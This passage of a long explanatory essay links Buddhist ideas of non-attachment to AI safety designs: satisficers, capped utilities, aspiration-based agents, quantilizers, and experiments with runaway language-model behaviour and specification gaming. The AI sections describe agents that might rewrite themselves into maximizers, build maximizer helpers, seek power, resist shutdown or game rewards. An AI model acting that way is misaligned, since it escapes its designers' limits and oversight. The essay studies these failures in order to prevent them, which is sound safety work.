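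Alt, in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1980), replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. Whales and elephants are species of mammal, but this doesn't show that mammals can't die out. Herman would also need to show that desire 1 or desire 3 must last forever, and Alt saw no reason to believe it. For example, someone who wants to end desire may come to want a teacher, and that desire goes away once they find one. The desire to end desire also goes away once it is fulfilled. Adding a desire at the start is like bending one's knees before a jump, which moves the jumper down at first but doesn't disobey the instruction to go up.

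This is a modern version of Ananda's answer. In *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism* (1980), Herman responded that the argument had always been about practice, and that the desire to end desire is peculiar because it defeats itself. Herman compared it to the paradox of hedonism, which the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick described in the nineteenth century, where people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it. But in the passage Herman quotes, Sidgwick denies that pursuing pleasure is futile and advises putting the goal out of sight to some extent. Herman's claim that the seeker can never succeed is much stronger.

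Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, took a position between the two. Suppose someone tells me to get rid of all my tools and never own another, but I can only do it by buying a tool-carrier. I carry the tools out, then get rid of the carrier too. Visvader agreed that this can work, but thought the last step was much harder with desires than with tools. A student who has removed one desire after another has relied throughout on what Visvader called the desiring mind, which still remains at the end. The student may not notice it, or may try to get rid of it by desiring to. Zen teachers set impossible-sounding tasks at this stage, such as expressing the truth without speech and without silence, to break the habit.

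Webster thinks the exchange wrongly treats desire as a single thing, and asks how Herman's seeker can come to let go without wanting to. If the wish to practice is chanda and the desire to be given up is tanha, much of the puzzle is resolved. This distinction doesn't settle everything, because the Unnabha dialogue uses chanda for both, but Ananda's reply addresses that case.

Alt's logical argument is stronger, though Visvader's worry still holds as a point about psychology. Reaching the park ends Unnabha's desire to reach it, but he may then want to go somewhere else, and a person could complete goal after goal without becoming less prone to craving. However, Visvader thought enlightened people would still wish to drink tea, go for a walk or help someone.

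### The raft and the lute

The parable of the raft is about what to do with the means once a goal is complete. A traveler on a dangerous shore finds no bridge or ferry, so he ties grass, branches and leaves into a raft and paddles across with his hands and feet. On the far side he thinks about how useful the raft has been and wonders whether to carry it on his head. The Buddha's monks agree that this would be a mistake, and that the traveler should leave the raft on the bank or sink it. The Buddha says his teaching is like the raft, for crossing over and not for holding on to.

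In his introduction to *The Water-Snake Simile*, a translation of the same discourse, Thanissaro argues that the traveler should hold on to the raft properly until he is across, though readers often take the raft to mean that one should hold the teaching lightly from the beginning. He draws on the passage just before the raft, where the Buddha describes a man who catches a water-snake by the tail and gets bitten, and another who avoids being bitten by pinning it with a forked stick and gripping it firmly by the neck. The second man is the model for how to study the teaching.

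The traveler with a raft on his head has started to value a means for its own sake. The Buddha uses the parable to warn against that error, which also explains why he turns next to the self in the same discourse. He lists the body, feelings, perceptions and even the whole cosmos as things people wrongly take to be "my self". Thanissaro adds that the Buddha doesn't ask his monks to believe instead that they have no self, since people can cling to that view too. But the parable gives no reason to let go of the raft in midstream, and a traveler who understood the lesson perfectly would still resist someone who tried to take it away halfway across.

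*About Soṇa* uses a lute to explain how hard to try. A monk named Sona has practiced walking meditation until the soles of his feet split and bled. He still isn't liberated, and he thinks about going home to enjoy his family's money and do good works with it. The Buddha reminds him that he used to play the *vina*, a kind of lute, and that it was out of tune when the strings were too tight or too loose. Similarly, the Buddha says, too much effort makes the mind restless and too little makes it lazy. Sona balances his effort and soon becomes an arahant.

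The advice leaves Sona's goal unchanged, though it can sound like a recommendation to aim lower. He eases off because straining was getting in the way, and he reaches the complete liberation he had wanted. If more effort had kept bringing him closer, the comparison would have given him no reason to stop. This case for moderation depends on how minds work, and it gives a person a reason to limit effort only where extra effort is counterproductive.

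### A vow to free every being

The Diamond Sutra belongs to the Mahayana, the later branch of Buddhism now dominant in East Asia, and its goal has no natural end. The earliest surviving Chinese translation dates from 402, and two of the oldest Sanskrit manuscripts date from around the sixth or seventh century (Harrison 2006, *Vajracchedikā Prajñāpāramitā*). In the sutra, a monk named Subhuti asks the Buddha how a bodhisattva, a person who seeks full awakening to help others, should think and act.

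The Buddha answers that a bodhisattva should resolve to bring all living beings to final nirvana, whether born from eggs or wombs, with or without bodies. Plum Village's *The Diamond That Cuts through Illusion* gives their number as "innumerable, immeasurable, infinite". The bodhisattva should also recognize that, when all beings have reached final nirvana, no being has been freed. Anyone who has the idea of a living being is not a bodhisattva.

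The sutra repeatedly takes a compound word and negates part of it. Earlier translators rendered the result along the lines of "worlds are not worlds, therefore they are called worlds", and many readers have taken such statements as mystical paradoxes. Harrison reads them as claims about what things lack. In Harrison's version, a world-system is "systemless", meaning that it contains no independent core of system-ness. In the same way, persons contain no permanent self that makes them who they are. They exist through a network of causes, and ordinary words for them still work. Sraddhapa, in *Diamond Sutra*, also explains the text by the idea that nothing exists independently of causes and conditions. Laukkonen and colleagues propose to build this idea, called emptiness, into AI systems.

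On this reading, the bodhisattva does help beings but doesn't think of them, or of himself, as separate and unchanging things. The Buddha applies this to giving. In Harrison's translation of *The Diamond Sutra*, he says a bodhisattva should give "without fixing" on any object and should form an aspiration to awakening that is likewise "unfixed". He then recalls a previous life in which a king cut off his limbs, and says he felt no ill will because he had no idea of a self at the time.

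The bodhisattva still intends to free everyone, but gives up the sense of being a rescuer, ownership of the achievement, and resentment toward people who get in the way. There is always another being to help, so this desire is never satisfied, whereas Unnabha's faded when he arrived. In the sutra, the Buddha also tells Subhuti that giving without fixation brings merit as hard to measure as space, and that teaching a single four-line verse brings far more merit than giving away a universe full of treasure. Someone could follow this advice to gain the merit, which is the same problem that liberation raised for readers of the Gita.

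The sutra also mentions the raft. Thanissaro complains that it reverses the parable, so that the traveler must let go of the raft in order to cross, rather than after crossing. The complaint seems fair, because in Harrison's translation the Buddha tells bodhisattvas not to take up any teaching in the first place, and cites the raft in support.

| Text | The goal | What the person lets go of | When the pursuit ends |
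|---|---|---|---|
| Unnabha and the park | Liberation, compared to reaching a park | The desire for the goal | On arrival |
| The raft | The far shore | The means of getting there | After the crossing |
| The lute | Liberation | Excess effort | On reaching liberation |
| The Diamond Sutra | Freeing all beings | Ideas of a self and of separate beings | No end in sight |

Non-grasping is therefore compatible with both finite and unlimited goals. In the discourses of the Pali Canon, practice has a stopping point because its goal can be completed, and in the simile of the lute, effort is moderate because the human mind has limits. A person whose goal is to free every being can act without grasping and still have endless work to do.

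### Zen in wartime Japan

The teaching that persons have no fixed self raises the troubling question of who gets hurt when one person kills another. Takuan Soho, a seventeenth-century Zen monk, wrote to a master swordsman that the sword, the man wielding it and his opponent are all empty. In the twentieth century, Zen teachers drew on such ideas to support Japan's wars.

In *Zen at War* (1997), the historian and Soto Zen priest Brian Victoria described how Japanese Zen leaders supported their country's wars. He quotes the teacher Harada Daiun Sogaku, who wrote in 1939 that to march when ordered to march, and to shoot when ordered to shoot, is a manifestation of the highest wisdom. Victoria also discusses Sugimoto Goro, an army officer and Zen practitioner who died in battle in China in 1937. Sugimoto valued Zen for soldiers because it helped them get rid of the self and become one with the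 emperor's will. After his death, his writings circulated widely as a model of loyalty.

A soldier trained in this way gave up his fear of death, his hope of personal gain and his worry about how things would turn out. In this report's terms, he had lost much of his attachment to self and at least two kinds of attachment to results. He still had an aim, set by the emperor and the army, and he could carry out his orders with less hesitation. Detachment made him easier to command, and whether that was good depended entirely on what he was ordered to do.

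Critics have challenged Victoria's handling of the evidence. Kemmyo Taira Sato, a Buddhist priest, had studied with D. T. Suzuki, the best-known interpreter of Zen in the West. In *The Eastern Buddhist* in 2008, Sato argued that Victoria had quoted Suzuki selectively and out of context, and that Suzuki's letters and other writings show opposition to militarism. Victoria defended the work in the same journal. Muho Noelke, a former abbot of the Zen temple Antaiji, raised similar objections to Victoria's translations of the teacher Sawaki Kodo.

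These disputes matter for the reputations of Suzuki and Sawaki, but they don't change the general finding. The Soto school publicly apologized for its wartime conduct in 1992, before Victoria's book appeared, and the Myoshinji branch of the Rinzai school did so in 2001. We can't tell from this history how much the teaching on detachment contributed. Pure Land Buddhists and Japanese Christian churches also supported the war, without any Zen doctrine of no-self. Nationalism and state pressure may explain most of the clergy's behavior, and Zen may have supplied the language they used to express their support.

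Buddhists also reply that this was a corruption of the teaching, and Victoria largely agrees. The eightfold path includes right action, and the first precept for both monks and laypeople is not to kill. The Buddha taught non-grasping alongside these, never as a complete guide to life. *About Soṇa* goes further, as Sona, once liberated, tells the Buddha that an arahant is devoted to six things, including the end of craving, the end of clinging and "non-afflictiveness", or not causing harm. He says this devotion comes from being free of passion, aversion and delusion, and not from attachment to rules.

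Part of this reply is clearly right, since Buddhist teachers joined detachment to compassion and non-harm from early on, and Harada and Sugimoto kept the detachment but subordinated compassion and non-harm to the state. The reply resembles Majithia's answer to the worry about a detached criminal, with the precepts in the role that duty has in the Gita. It also implies that detachment is not enough by itself.

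Sona makes a more ambitious claim, that harmlessness follows once craving, hatred and delusion are really gone. Sugimoto's example doesn't refute him, because a Buddhist can say that a man devoted to an emperor's conquests was still deluded. But then nobody can tell from a person's calm whether they have the right kind of non-attachment. It is easier to check whether someone keeps the precept against killing, because the precept concerns what people do.

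## Satisficing, or stopping at good enough

Unnabha's walk ended when he reached the park, but many goals have no natural end. Someone selling a house could always wait for a better offer, so they need some rule for when to stop. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people usually stop when they find something good enough.

### Simon's aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described how people with limited time and knowledge can make choices. They can set an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as good enough, and search until an option meets it. Simon called this satisficing in 1956. Traditional theory instead assumed an "economic man" who knows a great deal about his circumstances, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest.

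One of his examples was a seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house. An economist may object that the seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. But offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

An aspiration level can also be too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning program that chooses repeatedly between actions with uncertain rewards. The program values each action by subtracting the aspiration level from the action's reward, then multiplying the difference by the share of past trials in which it took that action. Suppose the level is 0.6, and the program has taken one action in 80% of trials and another in 20%, with an average reward of 0.5 from each. Their values are 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so the program tries the less familiar action.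 If both averaged 0.7, the values would be 0.08 and 0.02, and it would stay with the familiar one. When no action can reach the level, the program, like any satisficer, never settles on one. Simon expected people to lower their aspiration level after repeated failures.

Scholars disagree about whether satisficing is an alternative to maximizing or a way to maximize with less effort. In *Willpower Satisficing*, the philosopher Chappell treats Simon's version as a way to save effort in searching, and so in effect as a means to maximizing expected value. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe it as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing. The difference matters for AI because computers can search with little effort. An agent that stops early only to save effort will behave more like a maximizer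 as searching gets easier, while an agent with a fixed standard will not.

### Three rules that share a name

In discussions of AI, "satisficer" can refer to at least three ways of choosing. Suppose an agent's task is to have 100 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if it has at least 100 and 0 otherwise, so a plan's expected utility is the probability that the plan works.

Under search-and-stop, which is closest to Simon's idea, the agent considers plans one at a time and takes the first that reaches a threshold, say 0.90. Under threshold choice, it finds every plan that reaches 0.90 and picks one at random. Under capped utility, the agent's utility stops rising at 100 paperclips, and it takes the plan with the highest expected utility instead of applying a threshold to plans.

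| Plan | Probability of at least 100 paperclips | Search-and-stop | Threshold choice | Capped utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 0.95 | Takes it if it comes up first | 1 in 4 | Rejects it |
| Run the machine and count | 0.99 | Takes it if it comes up first | 1 in 4 | Rejects it |
| Count, hire guards and recount daily | 0.999 | Takes it if it comes up first | 1 in 4 | Rejects it |
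| Build a powerful maximizer to secure the paperclips | 0.9999 | Takes it if it comes up first | 1 in 4 | Takes it |

Search-and-stop depends on the order in which the agent thinks of plans. Simple plans may well come first, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. Threshold choice depends on how many plans of each kind there are. If the last plan were one of a thousand acceptable plans, the agent would choose it 0.1% of the time. In the table, raising the threshold to 0.97 would remove the simplest plan and increase the most extreme plan's chance to a third.

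An agent with a capped utility is still a maximizer, although people often call it a satisficer.

### Why capping utility doesn't make an agent mild

As with the pink car, a cap on utility doesn't limit how much effort the agent puts into making sure it has succeeded. Suppose it has made its 100 paperclips but is only 99% sure of that, because it may have miscounted. Its expected utility is 0.99. If counting again would make it 99.9% sure, the recount adds 0.009 to its expected utility. Another round with better cameras might bring it to 99.99% and add 0.0009. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but none is zero, so the agent keeps checking as long as it has resources left. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post that has shaped much of the later debate, that an agent with a bounded utility may obsessively count the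 paperclips it already has.

Subtracting a utility penalty for effort would eventually stop the agent. If every round of checking reduced utility by 0.001, the first recount would be worthwhile and the next would not. But the designer would then have to set a penalty for everything the agent might use up or damage, and designers want milder agents partly because they expect to leave something out of the utility function.

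Another option is to cap the expected number of paperclips. A commenter on Armstrong's post contrasted two formulas, which for a target of 100 paperclips and an uncertain number N are:

E[min(N, 100)] and min(E[N], 100)

The first formula caps each possible outcome and then takes the average, which gives the agent a reason to keep recounting. The second takes the average and then caps it. An agent using the second formula that is 99% sure of having 102 paperclips, and would otherwise have none, expects 100.98 and gains nothing by checking. However, it would be just as satisfied with a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million paperclips, because the expected yield is 100, even though that plan will almost certainly produce none. The first formula assigns this plan a value of only 0.0001.

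### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong's main target was the satisficer with a threshold for expected utility. If a maximizer and a satisficer have the same utility function U, the satisficer will sometimes pass over the action that the maximizer would take. Leaving aside cases where others penalize an agent for being a maximizer, this means that

E(U if the agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U if the agent satisfices U).

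A satisficer that can rewrite its own code therefore has an all-purpose plan, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. It doesn't need to work out a complicated strategy, because the maximizer can do that.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets it.

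Sally has this problem because she chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the show, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She would then act just as a maximizer would, but if several strategies met her target, she could still choose a less ambitious one.

Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer has no reason to change if it already expects to meet its target. Armstrong answered that if this were always so, the agent would never get anything done. But there are usually ordinary plans that would meet the target without the agent becoming a maximizer, so the title of the post overstates the case. A satisficer need not have a reason to become a maximizer, but it also has no reason to avoid becoming one or building one as a helper, and the helper might continue after the satisficer's target is met.

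Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed bans on such plans, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. That conclusion is stronger than his argument supports, because how often a satisficer takes an extreme plan depends on how difficult its task is. Many harmless plans will meet an easy target, while a very hard target may leave only extreme ones. Still, the threshold doesn't ensure that a satisficer will choose a harmless plan when one exists. Alex Turner later developed a formal argument that satisficers also tend to seek power.

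*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, accepts that maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. It presents quantilizers as a possible remedy because they also take into account how unusual an action is.

### Bradley's objection and the limit on effort

Satisficing also appears in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and the standard form of their theory requires people to bring about the best result they can. Many people find this too demanding, since almost anyone could give up more to help others. Satisficing consequentialism requires only a result that is good enough.

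In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley objected that satisficing permits pointless harm. Suppose rescuers are about to save twenty people from a flood, and ten survivors count as good enough. A bystander who could have stayed at home goes out and sends half of the rescuers away, so only ten people survive. The theory permits this because the result meets the standard, even though doing nothing would have been easier and better.

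One response is to accept less than the best only when there is a good reason. Chappell develops this into a view called constrained maximizing. An act is permissible if every alternative that would do more good would be both unacceptably burdensome and more burdensome than the act itself. The bystander's act is impermissible because staying at home was no burden. Someone who doesn't give away most of their income may still be acting permissibly, because giving that much would be too great a burden.

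Chappell measures the burden by willpower rather than by how much the person gives up. Giving away a large part of one's savings takes a great deal of resolve. If a person set up the same donation while sleepwalking, they would only have to leave it alone on waking, which seems easier even though the amount is the same. But a violent person might need enormous willpower to refrain from violence, so Chappell raises the limit for people who care too little about others. Otherwise, they could use their own bad character as an excuse.

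Constrained maximizing answers Bradley's objection, but it brings maximizing back, because the person must do as much good as possible within the limit. A machine has no obvious equivalent of willpower, so its designers would have to limit something else, such as money, computing time or side effects. The machine would still maximize within that limit, so its safety would depend on how complete the limit was.

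### Making too much as bad as too little

Another way to discourage excess is to make the agent's utility fall once it passes the target. The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that making extra reward worth less and less would not stop an agent with a single objective from trying to maximize it. They suggest a utility that peaks at the target:

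u = −|ω − R|

Here ω is the target and R is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. With a target of 100, a total of 100 scores 0, 98 scores −2, and 103 scores −3. An agent with this utility has no reason to collect more than the target, which also leaves more for others.

The body similarly keeps its temperature and blood sugar within a range, a process called homeostasis, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* that AI systems should have several goals of this type and keep them in balance. An agent with a target for each goal has less to gain from extreme measures.

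This design prevents deliberate overproduction, but it does not by itself stop the recounting. An agent that is 99% sure it has exactly 100 paperclips can still raise its expected utility by counting again. Whether it will depends on whether the formula scores each run separately or the average over many runs, a distinction Vamplew and colleagues make. An agent that makes no paperclips on half of its runs and 200 on the other half averages exactly 100, so it scores a perfect 0 on the average but −100 on each run. Scoring the average removes the reason to recount, but it does not penalize large differences between runs.

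### Aspirations in place of a score

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several collaborators have designed agents that don't maximize a score for the task. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest version, which aims to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given target. Suppose the target is 6, and the agent can choose between two actions with expected results of 2 and 8. A maximizer would always take the second action, but this agent takes it with probability 2/3, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 8 = 6.

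*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains all acceptable combinations of expected totals. One of its examples is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. For o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the aspiration set contains every combination with o, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10.

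The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. It uses this model to work out which totals it can still achieve. It then chooses probabilities for its next action and gives each possible action its own smaller aspiration set, so that the average stays within the original set. After acting, it observes the result, works out what it still has to achieve, and repeats the process. If the aspiration was achievable at the start, the method guarantees that the expected totals will fall within it. The proof assumes that the model is accurate, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can never return to a state it has left.

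Many plans will usually satisfy the aspiration, so Dima and colleagues choose among them using safety criteria that favor more conservative behavior. This addresses the main weakness of threshold choice, which is that picking at random among acceptable plans is safe only if harmful ones are rare. A safety criterion can steer the agent away from harmful plans even if they are common. It could also favor plans with predictable results, which would help avoid the long shots that a target for expected totals allows.

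The design therefore depends on good safety criteria. Not maximizing allows an agent to follow such criteria but doesn't provide them. The design also depends on a sensible aspiration, because an agent told to stop at a few trillion paperclips could still come into serious conflict with people who need the steel.

### Language models with a target to hold

People can also tell a language model to keep a quantity at a target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do this. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step the model saw the current state and its reward, and chose how much to add. Random changes pushed the quantities up or down, and if a quantity was too high, the model had to add nothing and wait.

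Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to hold at a target. When they had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes kept increasing one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved well for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second quantity regardless of its level and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased its additions by five at almost every step from step 31 onward, until it was adding 325 at a time. That quantity ended 10,978 above its target, while the other ended only 3 above. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models usually didn't recover once this kind of behavior began. The rewards fell as a quantity moved away from its target, so the models were not increasing it to get a higher reward on the task.

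Another task had no targets. At each step, the models divided up to ten units between two quantities. Each extra unit of a quantity was worth less than the last, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started evenly but gave all ten units to the first quantity from step 11 onward, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

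Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the behavior resembles a runaway optimizer, and offer several explanations. The models may fall back on a habit of maximizing acquired in training. They may also copy the pattern of their recent actions in the message history. The steady increase from 15 to 20 to 25 looks more like a continued number pattern than an attempt to achieve a goal, and the models' success with a single target also counts against a general tendency to maximize. But copying doesn't obviously explain why the drift began, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

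A radio engineering test gives some indirect support to the copying explanation. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a language model had to equalize the amount of information carried by several channels, and saw only their current state at each turn. When the experimenters reversed the strengths of the channels halfway through, the model changed its priorities at its next turn. The remaining inequality was 0.22 bits, compared with 0.55 when all channels had equal weight. The task was different, though, and a conventional algorithm did part of the work. A better test would be to run BioBlue with and without the message history.

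More capable models may also be better at holding back. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) placed groups of identical models in a simulated fishery, where catching too many fish destroys the stock. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full twelve months, typically by taking less than half of the fish in the first month. GPT-4o mini and several others took more than 70% and ran out of fish within one or two months. These models overfished from the start, whereas the models in BioBlue often behaved well at first, and a test with twelve monthly decisions is too short to reveal a failure that begins after 40 steps.

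## Quantilization, or choosing at random among the better actions

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Unlike satisficers, quantilizers take into account how unusual a plan is.

### Taylor's definition

A quantilizer has a utility function, which may leave out things that people care about. It also has a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person in the same job, would take each action. A setting q, above 0 and at most 1, controls how selective it is. It chooses in four steps:

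1. Take the base distribution over the available actions.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best ones until their probabilities add up to q.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability

Q(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it is not.

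An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the trusted source. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the source might take.

The fraction q measures probability, not the number of actions. Suppose an agent thinks of fifty slight variations on one strange plan. A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable plans would then be much more likely to choose some version of the strange plan. A quantilizer would be no more likely to choose one, because the fifty variations share the small probability that a person would try the plan at all.

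The safety guarantee follows from the formula. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the utility function misses, with c(a) ≥ 0. No action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted source when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, or why, as long as actions from the trusted source do little harm on average.

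MIRI gave the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by making more people die of something else first. A person would almost never try this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to try it either, however well the plan scores. A quantilizer is also unlikely to seize resources, block a shutdown or hand the task over to a maximizer, if the trusted source would rarely do these things.

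Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee on hidden costs has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Suppose a designer requires that the expected hidden cost never exceed 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. All of the cost might fall on a single action, so a strategy meets this requirement only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To get the most expected utility under that limit, the agent should give the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The proof doesn't show which q the designer should use, or whether the guarantee is strong enough for the task.

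### A thousand plans

Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The plans' scores are evenly spaced from 0.001 to 1, and the plan with the highest score causes a harm of 10 that the utility function does not count.

| Rule | Plans it chooses from | Chance of the harmful plan | Average score | Average after hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
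| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | −9.00 |

Going from the base distribution to q = 0.1 almost doubles the average score and adds little harm. Lowering q further to 0.01 adds less than 0.05 to the score and makes the harmful plan ten times as likely. The best setting here is about q = 0.14, which gives an average of 0.86 after subtracting the hidden harm.

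The result depends heavily on how bad the harmful plan is. With a hidden harm of 1,000, the base distribution averages −0.50 and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages −9.05. Copying the person would then be better than quantilizing, and doing nothing would be better still if it is worth 0. A designer who knew exactly which plan was harmful could forbid it. Without that knowledge, the designer needs a rough estimate of how much hidden harm the trusted source causes to choose q well.

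### Repeated choices

A 1% risk may be acceptable once, but an agent that works all day makes many choices. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 faces 100 independent choices like this one, the probability that it picks a harmful plan at least once is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

The person has about a 10% chance of making at least one harmful pick over the same number of choices, and would need about 1,000 choices to reach 63%. With q = 0.01, a harmful pick at some point is almost certain.

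If the harms from separate choices add up, the expected total is still no more than 1/q times the person's. The guarantee is much weaker when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose an agent writes a program one character at a time, and at each step a person would be equally likely to type either of two characters. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always types the one with the higher score. Each step at most doubles a character's probability, but after 30 steps the agent is certain to have typed a sequence that the person would type about once in a billion attempts. If that sequence is a harmful program, checking each step separately would not reveal the problem.

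One remedy is to quantilize over whole plans. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and its base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. Quantilizing each number separately with q = 1/8 gives an average score of 1.875, but makes some pairs 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over the pair with q = 1/8 lowers the average to 1.67, but guarantees that no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. The agent also has to compare complete plans in advance, including how it would respond to events along the way, which is much harder for a month of work than for two numbers.

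### What the base distribution has to supply

The guarantee limits the quantilizer's risk only relative to that of its trusted source, so a quantilizer with a risky source is dangerous. If the source takes a disastrous action 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might take it every time. Designers also rarely know the true probabilities of the source's actions. In practice they would train a model to imitate people, and that model might give too much probability to actions people almost never take.

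The guarantee is also weak for difficult tasks. If one human attempt in a million would succeed, an agent needs a q of around one in a million to usually succeed, and the guarantee then allows up to a million times the hidden harm expected from a human attempt. Quantilizing is better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well and where a moderate improvement would be useful.

Taylor found a less obvious weakness in cases where ordinary actions have very good or very bad effects. Suppose a person's actions cause hidden harms averaging 100 and hidden benefits averaging 101. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the average harm to as much as 1,000, and it might lose the benefits altogether, since the guarantee doesn't protect them.

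### When imitation or maximizing is safer

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out how much hidden benefits matter. Carey divides an action's true value into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution. Carey assumes that the demonstrators don't do too badly on the implicit reward, with I averaging at least −k over the demonstrations. In the example of the thousand plans, k is 0.01.

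The strategy with the best guaranteed performance depends on what I could be.

| What the explicit reward may miss | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilizing, with a suitable q | Quantilizer's average U, minus k/q |
| Benefits of any size, harms up to c | Maximizing or imitation | Highest U minus c, or demonstrators' average U minus k |
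| Benefits and harms of any size | Imitation | Demonstrators' average U, minus k |

Quantilizing loses its advantage when hidden benefits can be unlimited, because we can then infer very little from the demonstrators' average. Their best-scoring actions might do enormous hidden harm while their other actions do enough hidden good to make up for it, and a quantilizer would keep only the harmful ones. If harms can't exceed c, a quantilizer could still lose the full c, the same as a maximizer, which would score higher. If harms have no limit, the only way to preserve the balance of harm and good is to take each action exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

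Even when there are no hidden benefits, the best q may be 1, which is plain imitation. This happens when the better actions score only slightly higher than the average one, so being selective adds risk for almost no gain.

For most real tasks, the assumption of no hidden benefits can't be literally true, since people do good that nobody thought to write down. It may be close enough for a narrow job such as sorting invoices, where a clerk can cause serious trouble but is unlikely to do enormous unrecorded good. For an agent with broad powers, imitation has the safer guarantee.

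### Tests in simple games

Carey tested these ideas in three computer games, each with an explicit reward that differed from the real aim. In Mountain Car, the aim was for a car in a valley to reach a finish line quickly, but the explicit reward was how far right the car was at each moment. In Hopper, the aim was for a simulated robot to travel forward without falling, but the explicit reward was how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the ordinary score, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

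Agents trained to maximize the explicit reward exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring fraction of human games, did better than the maximizers at the intended task in each game.

Quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat an agent that copied all the human games, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

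A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 3,835 recorded games of Hopper, so q = 0.01 left about 38 games to learn from. The same setting would leave about four of the 380 pinball games. The theory assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the top fraction of actions, but a real agent has to learn to do this from examples.

An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), also found that quantilizing did better than maximizing. Its experiment used a grid on which goal tiles were worth 0.9 and one faulty tile reported a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A standard learning program spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent received about the same reported reward and much more real reward, though its results varied more. The agent's best setting depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer might not know.

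### Taking the best of n samples

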